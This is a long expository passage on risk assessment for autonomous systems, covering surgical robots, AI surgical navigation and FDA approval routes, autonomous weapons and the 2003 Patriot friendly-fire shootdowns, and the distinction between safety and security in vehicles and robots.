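Soft tissue is harder to operate on autonomously than bone because it stretches and moves when an instrument touches it. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that learned to carry out part of a gallbladder removal by imitating people. It clipped and cut the tubes and vessels that connect the gallbladder to the body. The tests were ex vivo, meaning the organs were no longer in a living animal.

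The system has two learned components. One plans the next step and gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the other turns the instruction into movements. If the first component detects a mistake, it issues a corrective instruction, such as to move the left gripper closer. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the researchers trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, they deliberately put the robot in a bad position and showed it how to recover.

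The robot then completed the procedure on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen in training. It corrected the mistakes it made, including once aiming a clip at two tubes instead of one.

Eight successes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which the robot would succeed on all eight organs only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.31.

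The true failure rate could therefore be as high as 31%. The rule of three would give 37.5%, but it is accurate only for low rates. To show a failure rate below 1%, the researchers would need 299 successes in a row. American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so a 1% failure rate would mean about 7,000 failures a year if robots did all the operations.

The bound also applies only to similar organs and the same steps. A living patient bleeds and breathes, and may have inflammation or scars that hide the anatomy. The researchers used red dye to imitate blood, which tests whether the robot can cope with a change in appearance but not whether it can stop a bleed.

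A complete operation would also have more steps, each with a chance of failure. If an operation has 20 steps and the robot has a 99% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If it can recover from nine out of ten mistakes, that chance rises to 98%. This is a good reason to train robots to correct their mistakes, although some, such as cutting the wrong duct, may be impossible to undo.

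### AI-assisted navigation

Software can contribute to an injury even if it never moves an instrument. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, which take place close to the brain and major arteries. Its maker, Acclarent, added a machine-learning algorithm to the system in 2021.

TruDi had then been on the market for three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Babel's *Reuters*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation. By late 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other incidents, including at least ten injuries (Vice's *AI-Powered Tools in the Operating Room Is Probably a Bad Idea* gives the same figures). In many of these reports, the system had allegedly misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments.

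Two patients who had strokes have sued. Tangermann reports in *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* that one suit alleges Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the company, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

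The number of reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25. The algorithm may have made the system worse, or surgeons may have used it more. If they used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. To separate these explanations, an investigator would need the number of operations with each software version, which the summaries don't include, and logs that compare the displayed position with the true one.

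More AI navigation systems are reaching hospitals. In July 2026 the FDA authorised TESSA, which overlays a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy on live video during joint surgery (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*). Such a system would rank low on a scale of autonomy because the surgeon makes every cut. But a surgeon who cannot see behind the tissue may have no independent way to check what the screen shows.

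### Routes to approval

The FDA treats surgical robots as moderate-risk devices, and most reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. It can often do this without testing the device on patients. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues identified, 44 went through 510(k).

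The other five went through De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device with no predicate. The FDA assesses the risks directly, and if it grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. TESSA also went through De Novo review. The strictest procedure, premarket approval, is for high-risk devices and might apply to future robots at Levels 4 and 5.

The main criticism of 510(k) is that small differences can add up, which Lee and colleagues call "predicate creep". Suppose one robot holds a camera, the next also holds an instrument, a third moves the instrument along a planned path, and a fourth plans the path itself. Each closely resembles the one before, but the last makes decisions that the first did not. Experts told Reuters they had a similar concern about manufacturers getting clearance for AI devices by comparing them with devices that have no AI.

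Recalls provide some support for this criticism. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* cites research that linked 60 AI-assisted devices to 182 recalls, at least 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls suggest that the FDA's review missed some problems, though they may mean that manufacturers found and corrected faults quickly.

One argument for 510(k) is that premarket approval takes much more time and money. Lee and colleagues warn that requiring premarket approval could slow innovation, keep small companies out and leave specialties with small markets further behind. Surgeons can also review the plans of current Level 2 and 3 robots, which reduces the risk. These arguments are reasonable for a better gripper or camera, but weaker when an update transfers a decision from the surgeon to the software, because the predicate's record then provides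 little evidence about the new function. Lee and colleagues suggest making the requirements for equivalence depend on the level of autonomy, but note that risk also depends on the procedure.

Another problem is that manufacturers may want to retrain learned software after approval. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they could introduce. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a stitching robot might plan to retrain it on more patients with scars and release the update only if it passes a fixed set of tests. A change outside the plan, such as letting the robot choose where to cut, could require a new review.

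Manufacturers also use technical standards to support their applications. IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment to the general safety standard for electrical medical devices. It covers basic safety and essential performance, meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Meeting the standard is evidence that the manufacturer has dealt with known hazards, but it does not show how often patients will be harmed.

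In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires an independent organisation called a notified body to assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. The manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation, and may use clinical data from another device only if it can show that the two devices have equivalent technical, biological and clinical characteristics. A European manufacturer can therefore also argue from similarity, but if its robot has new decision-making software, it would have to explain why data from a robot without that software still apply.

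## Unintended harm from weapons

Since weapons are meant to harm some people, a safe weapon is one that poses no unreasonable risk to its operators, friendly forces or civilians. Some risks are ordinary, such as a missile exploding in its launcher, and the American armed forces grade these with the matrix in *MIL-STD-882E*. The risk of an unintended engagement is harder to assess, because it depends on what the operators meant to attack.

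A soldier with a rifle usually has a particular target in mind, but the operator of an autonomous weapon may only give it a description, such as any tank in a certain valley during the next hour. If the weapon then destroys a tractor that resembles a tank to its sensors, the engagement is unintended, even if every part worked as designed. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) counts any departure from the operator's intentions as a failure, whether caused by a broken part, a software error, new surroundings or hacking.

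### Safety, law and morality

A safe weapon is not necessarily lawful. Under the law of war, the rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

An air-defence crew that mistakenly shoots down a friendly military aircraft has caused an unintended engagement, but neither rule exists to protect friendly combatants. Conversely, if a commander ordered a drone to destroy a hospital full of patients and the drone worked as intended, that would be a war crime but not a safety failure.

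Whether people should delegate killing to a machine is a separate moral question, because someone may object to it even if the machine never selects the wrong soldier. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Better engineering could make a weapon more predictable, but it would not resolve a moral objection to its targeting people.

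Safety evidence matters to military lawyers because both rules depend partly on how often a weapon makes mistakes. If a drone often mistakes buses for troop carriers, a commander cannot reliably direct it at military targets on a busy street, though using it in an empty desert might be acceptable. Proportionality requires the commander to estimate civilian harm before an attack. Suppose a weapon has a one-in-50 chance of hitting an apartment block instead of its target and killing the 100 civilians inside. The expected toll from this error is two deaths, which the commander must consider along with any civilian harm expected from hitting the right target. The law sets no maximum error rate, so the commander must still make a judgement even when the error rate is known precisely.

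### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, a British Tornado GR4A, was returning to an air base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23. Both men aboard died. The second, an American F/A-18C, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk on April 2. Two Patriot missiles hit it and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004).

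The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated the Patriot's performance in the war. In its public summary, it reports that one aircraft was misclassified as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It cautions that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, but identifies three main weaknesses.

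The first was the equipment for telling friend from foe. A ground station sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. The American version, called Mode IV, performed very poorly in Iraq. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to The Register, the British inquiry linked the loss of the Tornado to a failure of its own identification system. The inquiry also found that the Patriot crew lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

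The second weakness was that the batteries received little information from elsewhere. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships lacked adequate communication links and software for sharing what they detected, although commanders tended to assume that they shared it. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

The third was how the system operated. The board describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and says that the Army trained crews to trust the software, so their trust was more than the automation complacency that test drivers can develop. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that the officers' training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

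Patriots were so heavily automated because a crew that stops to check each target in a heavy missile attack may act too late. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days, so the crews were mostly watching friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft.

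In a third incident, an American fighter fired on a Patriot battery that appeared to be an enemy missile site. Fox News reported that the Patriot had first tracked the fighter by mistake. Human control of the fighter did not prevent this unintended attack.

### Rare errors and many friendly aircraft

The same two shootdowns can look frequent or extremely rare, depending on the measure of exposure.

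| Exposure | Amount | Rate of friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | About 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the 18% figure, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 2% to 52%. The last row multiplies 41,000 flights by about 60 Patriot units, which assumes that every unit could observe every flight once. The Defense Science Board says only that the possible observations numbered in the millions.

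The board pointed out that even very rare errors can kill when there are so many opportunities for them. If each observation carried a one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown, the chance of at least one over 2.5 million observations would be about 92%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about one in 49 million. These figures assume that errors are independent, but one broken transponder could leave an aircraft unidentified by every battery it passes.

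Rare errors are also a problem because most aircraft are friendly. If a radar follows 100,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile, and its software recognises 99% of the hostile tracks but wrongly classifies 1% of the others as hostile, it will flag 99 hostile tracks and 999 that are not hostile.

- Of the 100 hostile tracks, it correctly identifies 99.
- Of the 99,900 other tracks, it wrongly calls 999 hostile.
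- Of the 1,098 tracks it calls hostile, only 99, or about 9%, really are.

A crew that fired at every track the software labels hostile would therefore be wrong about ten times out of 11, even though it classifies 99% of tracks correctly. For nine out of ten hostile labels to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 9,000.

The result depends heavily on the share of tracks that are hostile. If half were hostile, as they might be in a heavy missile attack, 99% of the hostile labels would be correct. An army that tested the software only in simulated missile attacks could reasonably trust its labels in those conditions, but be badly misled when most tracks were friendly. This may be why the Patriot's protocol suited the conditions in Iraq so poorly.

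A reliable second check can help a great deal. Suppose the crew also queries each track that the software labels hostile, and that hostile aircraft never reply while friendly ones fail to reply 5% of the time. About 50 of the 999 false alarms would remain, and about two thirds of the tracks still labelled hostile would really be hostile. If friendly aircraft failed to reply 30% of the time, that share would be only a quarter. These figures assume that the two checks fail independently.

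### Why road-safety methods transfer poorly

Waymo's safety record is informative because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles in the kind of traffic they will continue to drive in. Few weapons have a comparable record. By the statistical rule of three, an army would need about 3,000 engagements without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is unintended, whereas Patriot missile systems had 11 engagements in a month of war in Iraq.

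Armies can collect more evidence about false alarms. They could run an air-defence system near a busy airport for months with its launchers disabled and count how often it labels an airliner as hostile. This would show how the software handles ordinary traffic, but in war, aircraft may be damaged, fly unusual routes or have faulty transponders. Exercises are closer to war. The failures of Mode IV show that exercises can reveal a real danger, but also that an army may have the evidence and not act on it.

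A bigger problem is that an enemy will try to change the conditions to exploit a weapon's weaknesses, whereas the weather doesn't adapt to those of a driverless car. An enemy who discovers that a drone ignores vehicles under nets will start using nets, and may make civilian vehicles resemble military ones. Jamming and false signals can have similar effects. Statistical methods that rely on past conditions then work poorly. Testers can have a team play the enemy, but the results show only how the weapon performs against the tricks that team thought of.

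Outsiders also have little data to check. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The newest public edition dates from 2018. Armies have some reason for secrecy, since an enemy could exploit a list of situations in which a weapon makes mistakes. But secrecy prevents independent researchers from checking the results as they did for Waymo.

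Reports from current wars show how widely armies use the technology, but they don't provide an error rate. Weapons with autonomous functions and varying degrees of human oversight have raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* cites a Washington Post report that an AI chatbot helped American forces identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. The chatbot helped choose targets and was not itself an autonomous weapon. To calculate an error rate, an investigator would need to know how many of those targets were wrong and how many of them the people involved had already rejected.

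Individual disasters do not show how often weapons cause unintended harm. NDTV reports that the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. The report does not attribute the strike to AI. Even if investigators found that a machine had misidentified the school, they would need to know how many targets similar systems had assessed to calculate an error rate.

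### Damage before a human can intervene

Autonomous weapons lack reliable error rates, so much of the debate about them concerns what happens after the first mistake. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that autonomy increases the damage a weapon can do before someone stops it. The potential damage depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how long a failure lasts before a person responds.

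Suppose a launcher with 20 missiles can fire every ten seconds and starts to mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones. If a person must approve every shot, that person may notice the first mistake and refuse the second shot. If a supervisor instead needs 25 seconds to understand the problem and stop the launcher, it would fire three times first. If nobody can intervene, the launcher may fire all 20 missiles, and fifty launchers with the same software fault could fire 1,000.

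An autonomous weapon with a lower error rate might still do more unintended harm, because it can repeat a mistake before it stops. Suppose a weapon that needs approval for every shot makes one mistake in 1,000 engagements and destroys one friendly vehicle per mistake. An autonomous version makes only one mistake in 10,000 engagements but destroys 20 friendly vehicles before it stops. Over 10,000 engagements, the first would destroy about ten friendly vehicles and the second about 20.

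Scharre also argues that accidents in complex systems are inevitable given enough time. This is a weaker argument against autonomy, because it also applies to weapons under human control. The rate and size of the accidents matter more than whether they eventually happen. He accepts that people make mistakes and commit atrocities, and that simple autonomous weapons may pose manageable risks in limited settings. His assessment also assumes that the weapon can do its basic job lawfully under most conditions.

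The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Scharre cites, argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that it was too early to ban them. A frightened soldier with a second to decide may shoot at someone in a doorway who turns out to be a civilian. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait for better evidence, even if this means losing the robot. It also doesn't act out of anger or revenge.

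Arkin's argument is plausible where waiting helps the machine identify people more accurately. It is weaker where the machine cannot tell a fighter from a civilian however long it observes them, or where waiting would endanger soldiers nearby. Commanders may also want robots to shoot quickly, in which case a robot's lack of fear would not make it more cautious.

Arkin could be right that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and Scharre could also be right that machines' worst mistakes are larger. Thousands of copies of a program may all misjudge the same figure at the same moment, whereas frightened soldiers do not. Whether autonomous weapons would harm fewer people than soldiers depends on the size of each effect. Measuring these effects would require comparable data on soldiers and machines in the same kinds of fighting.

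Scharre prefers to combine human judgement with automation wherever possible. This works best if the operator can check the machine's label for a target against other information, such as a camera image or a report from another radar.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these risks is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but a person does not have to approve every shot. When the revision came out, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

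Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should keep to the time and area its operators intended, and stop or request further instructions if it cannot. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that operators must have training in what the system can and cannot do, and an interface they can readily understand. These requirements address several weaknesses in the Patriot case, but the directive sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements.

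Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, such as by missiles. In 2023 the Pentagon added another for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, provided the weapons target equipment and not people, Breaking Defense reported. A new system with the Patriot's role might therefore avoid senior review, although it would still need testing. Defensive weapons have little time to wait for a person to decide, but a weapon that targets only equipment can still kill people if it fires on a friendly crewed aircraft.

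Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive's definitions are also in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they need an update but not a complete replacement.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI, and there have been no clear reports of one since, so the 2023 version appears to still be in force. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but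 the panel's approval does not make them law.

The April targeting doctrine envisions a move towards systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not necessarily conflict with the doctrine, which describes a possible future. If the Pentagon does adopt such systems, the people monitoring them could face the same difficulty as the Patriot crews, who had little time and poor information when they needed to correct a largely automatic weapon.

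### Legal reviews and faster approval

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts its own legal reviews of new weapons.

Reviewers of an autonomous weapon need to know how it identifies targets and how often it makes mistakes in the places where the military intends to use it. A drone that is lawful against ships on the open sea may be unlawful in a crowded harbour. Reviewers may also have to repeat their work after a software update. Each government assesses its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish its reviews, so other countries cannot easily tell how demanding a review was.

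The Pentagon has tried to speed up this process for weapons that shoot down drones. A memorandum that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026 calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials can grant temporary approval if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memorandum, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

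The memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon. This is reasonable, because enemy drones can kill soldiers while a defence against them awaits approval. Avoiding repeated reviews also makes sense if the conditions are the same. But as the base-rate example shows, an unaltered system that is accurate at a front line full of enemy drones could produce mostly false alarms near a civilian airfield, so reviewers would have to treat that as a different use.

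### Limits on area, time and targets

Commanders can reduce the danger without knowing the exact error rate by limiting where, how long and against what a weapon may operate. Suppose a drone misidentifies one in 10,000 civilian vehicles as military and attacks it. If it searches a town for four hours and encounters 500 civilian vehicles an hour, it has an 18% chance of attacking at least one. If the same drone searches a quiet road near the front for half an hour and encounters only five in total, the chance is one in 2,000.

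Restricting target types can also help. A weapon that attacks only objects with the speed and path of an incoming missile is less likely to hit a person than one that looks for people carrying rifles. Scharre thought the clearest lawful uses of autonomous weapons were undersea operations and attacks on military vehicles away from civilians. The safe corridors that the Defense Science Board proposed would have kept friendly aircraft out of the Patriots' way.

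Limits on where and when a weapon may operate are easier to check than a very low failure rate, because a commander can specify them in advance. But they depend on the weapon determining its position correctly and on the area remaining as the commander expects. For example, refugees may enter an empty valley after the attack begins. Tight limits also make a weapon less useful, so armies may relax them when they most need the weapon.

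### The November 2026 review conference

Countries have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. At a session that ended on September 4, 2026, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed from a draft, according to a Washington Post report summarised by RTVI and UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. The deleted passages would have required autonomous weapons to operate predictably and reliably, and a person to verify AI-selected targets before a strike. The Post relied on anonymous sources, and neither government answered its questions.

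Requiring verification would have given a person a chance to catch each mistake before anyone was hurt. The word "reliably" would have been harder to enforce, because countries would still have had to agree on an acceptable error rate and how to measure it.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on November 21. The parties agreed that government experts would spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate and pointed to a recent UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

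Khaama Press reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Because the convention works by consensus, any party can block a binding agreement when the experts finish their work in 2028.

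## Security and operational safety

Operational safety concerns ordinary use, while security concerns people who deliberately misuse, alter or disable a machine. Armies expect enemies to look for weaknesses in their weapons, but driverless cars and surgical robots can be attacked too. A machine can have one kind of protection without the other. A surgical robot that is hard to attack may be unsafe because its joints are worn, and a car with an excellent crash record may have a weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

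### Intent and direction

Engineers do not agree on where safety ends and security begins. Kriaa (2016) notes in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems* that German and Spanish each use one word for both, and electrical engineers use the English words differently from nuclear engineers. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications and found that they were inconsistent and overlapped. Their framework sorts the definitions by whether the risk is malicious or accidental, and by where it originates and what it affects.

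Safety and security can be distinguished by intent, according to whether the harm comes from an accident or an attack. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) treats the presence of an intelligent, malicious adversary as the fundamental difference, because such a person can act outside the limits that the designers considered. The definitions of operational safety and security above also make this distinction.

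One way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows this distinction from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby and offers it as a simple way to see the difference, not as a complete definition.

### A sticker, a traffic cone and a jammed drone

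When safety and security problems are distinguished by intent, the same failure can count as either. Suppose a sticker makes a stop sign unreadable, and a driverless car drives through the junction without stopping. This is a safety problem if a teenager put the sticker there to advertise a band, but a security problem if someone put it there to cause crashes. The car fails in the same way in both cases, and the same improvement would prevent it.

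The split by direction treats both stickers alike, but it is unclear whether they are safety or security problems. The car endangers people at the junction, which is a matter of safety, but something in the environment first disrupted the car, which is a matter of security. Taken literally, this split would make even snow on the sign a security problem. Zhao avoids this by counting only threats such as attacks and misuse, but then the definition depends on intent again.

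Suppose a prankster puts a traffic cone on the bonnet of a robotaxi, and the car stops and waits for help. This is a security problem if the test is intent, because the prankster acted deliberately. The case is less clear if security requires malice, since he may only want to amuse his friends. It is also a security problem if the test is the direction of harm, because the environment has disabled the system. But if the stopped car blocks an ambulance, the system is harming its environment, so the prank is a safety problem as well.

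A drone that loses its satellite signal might crash in an empty field or strike the wrong building. If security and safety are distinguished by the direction of harm, the crash is a security failure because the drone is harmed, and the strike is a safety failure because the drone harms something else, even if the same kind of jamming caused both. If they are distinguished by intent, both outcomes are security failures when an enemy jammed the signal and safety failures when a friendly radio interfered with it by accident.

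The split by intent is more useful for estimating likelihood, because attackers adapt to a machine's defences, unlike bad weather. The split by direction is a useful reminder to ask who or what could be hurt. Either split can leave a hazard unaddressed if a company uses it to divide up the work. The safety team might leave the sticker to the security team because it is an attack, while the security team leaves it to the safety team because nobody touched the software.

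### Why attack likelihood is not a frequency

Engineers can estimate the rate of random faults from past failures. Kriaa explains that accidental hazards are fairly stable over time, so experience with them is a reliable guide. Attacks are less predictable because they depend on the attackers' skills and motivation, among other things. The argument against treating the likelihood of an attack as a frequency has five steps:

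1. A past rate predicts a future rate only if the conditions that produced it persist, and engineers can apply it separately to each machine only if the machines fail independently.
2. Attackers choose their moment, so attacks may come when they will do the most harm.
3. Attackers adapt to defences, so the conditions change because of what the defenders do.
4. Attackers can reuse one weakness in every machine that has it, so the machines do not fail independently.
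5. A past rate of attacks is therefore a poor basis for predicting future ones.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 has a one-in-3,000 chance per year of losing its brakes through a random fault. The fleet will have one such fault a year on average. By the Poisson formula, it will have none in 37% of years and five or more in about one year in 270.

Suppose instead that all 3,000 cars share a software weakness, and that there is a one-in-3,000 chance per year that someone uses it to disable the brakes of the whole fleet. The average is still one brake failure a year, but in almost every year there are none, and in a year with an attack all 3,000 cars lose their brakes together.

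An attacker can make the attack worse by choosing when it happens. If a brake failure at a random moment injures someone one time in ten, the random faults cause an average of 0.1 injuries a year. An attacker could wait for rush hour, when half of the failures might injure someone. The attack would then injure 1,500 people, an average of 0.5 a year, which is five times the average for the random faults.

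The fleet's record also provides much less evidence about the attack than about random brake faults. Five years of driving amount to 15,000 car-years, enough to expect about five such faults. Because the attack would affect the whole fleet, the same period counts as only five years of observation. Even if attackers behaved the same way every year, five years without an attack would be consistent with an annual probability as high as 45%. No company could therefore derive the example's one-in-3,000 chance from its own records.

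In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took over some functions of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a motorway. They left the car unable to accelerate. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to correct the shared weakness in their software. No part of the Jeep had broken, so a count of component failures would not have revealed the danger. The demonstration proved that an attack was possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often criminals would attempt one.

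The argument is strongest for rare attacks on a whole fleet. It is weaker for common crimes such as car theft, where so many thieves act separately that insurers can estimate a rate and revise it as methods change. Even if the argument is right, an assessor can still state a degree of belief, such as a 10% chance of an attack next year. Kriaa's own method estimates probabilities for attacks as well as failures. However, such estimates depend on the assessor's judgement about the attackers, and a long period without attacks does little to confirm them.

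### Grading attacks by feasibility

Manufacturers need a way to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles that ISO (2021) published jointly with SAE International, they assess how feasible an attack is rather than how often it will occur. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software company itemis, explains that attackers choose the path of least effort, so assessors should rate how much effort an attack would take.

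According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the standard grades the feasibility of an attack as high, medium, low or very low. The less effort the attack takes, the higher the grade. In one of the standard's three approaches, the assessor scores five factors and, according to documentation from the engineering software company No Magic, adds the scores to get the grade.

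The scores below are invented. Higher scores mean the attack is harder. A total above 30 means very low feasibility, and a total of 10 or less means high feasibility.

| Factor | What the assessor asks | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does it take to find the weakness and use it? | 8 | 1 |
| Expertise | How skilled must the attacker be? | 8 | 1 |
| Knowledge | How much confidential information about the car does the attacker need? | 7 | 0 |
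| Access | How hard is it to reach the car for long enough? | 3 | 3 |
| Equipment | How specialised are the tools? | 6 | 1 |
| Total | | 32 | 6 |

An attack on a car may at first require months of work by a team of experts. If someone then publishes a ready-made tool, the attack's feasibility can rise from very low to high in a day, even though the car has not changed. The failure rate of a brake valve would not change like this. A feasibility grade can therefore go out of date unless assessors revise it as new tools appear.

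Grading attacks by feasibility is reasonable when their frequency is unknown, because an assessor can often judge the effort an attack would take without predicting who will attempt it. But feasibility leaves out motive, so a grade can overstate the risk. Few people drop bricks from motorway bridges, though anyone could. In war a grade can understate the risk. An attack on a drone may be "very low" in feasibility for a criminal because it takes experts and months of work, but an enemy army may have both.

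The grades are also partly subjective. *WOLVES* (Shaikh and Nguyen, 2025) uses simulation to estimate one of the five factors, the attacker's window of opportunity, which could reduce reliance on expert opinion. Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) warn in *PSP Framework* that feasibility models from information technology may not suit cars. An attacker can buy a used car of the right model and study it at home, whereas a company can lock its servers in a guarded room.

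### Where safety and security conflict

Attackers can exploit some safety features. In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington tested attacks on the Raven II, a remotely operated surgical robot. They found that an attacker could abuse its emergency stop with very little effort. They also tested whether existing security measures could protect the robot. They expected most of the attacks to be relevant to other remotely operated robots.

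An emergency stop is meant to work immediately and whenever there is doubt. If a car stops at any sign of trouble, a faulty sensor is less likely to cause a crash, but anyone who can create such a sign can stop the car. A prankster can do this with a traffic cone and no computer. Someone who could trigger the same response across the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 might block a city's streets without damaging any of the cars.

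Stopping is also not always safe. A car that halts in a motorway tunnel may cause a crash, and a surgical robot that freezes while a patient is bleeding leaves the surgeon to finish by other means. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* describes a railway that could not run any trains after its IT scheduling system failed, because it needed that system to operate safely. There was no crash, but passengers lost the whole service, which might be what an attacker wanted.

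A machine that verifies every command before obeying it responds more slowly. If a remote supervisor orders a car travelling at 20 metres per second to stop, and the car takes half a second to verify the order, it travels another 10 metres before it starts to brake. If a poor connection stretches the check to two seconds, it travels 40. Without the check, an attacker could send the order. Deciding whether to require a check is harder for a weapon, because a slow check delays an order to cease fire, but an enemy who can forge that order can disarm the defence.

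Designers can reduce these conflicts. A surgical robot could have a physical stop button beside the patient that works without a security check, while commands sent over the network require one. A driverless car could pull over instead of stopping in its lane. It could also compare several sensors before deciding that something is wrong. This would make it harder for an attacker to fool, but may delay its response to a real danger.

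Software updates create a conflict between security and safety testing for as long as the machine is in use. When researchers discover a weakness, the security team will want to fix it within days, but assessors may want millions of miles of driving before they trust the new version. Until the update is installed, every car remains open to attack, but a rushed update may introduce a new fault into all of them. Zhao adds that attackers can also get in through the remote update channel.

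### Joint analysis

Since a measure that helps with one kind of danger may worsen the other, safety and security teams need some way to compare their work. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, distinguish four relationships between safety and security measures:

- **Antagonism:** the measures conflict. A locked door keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire.
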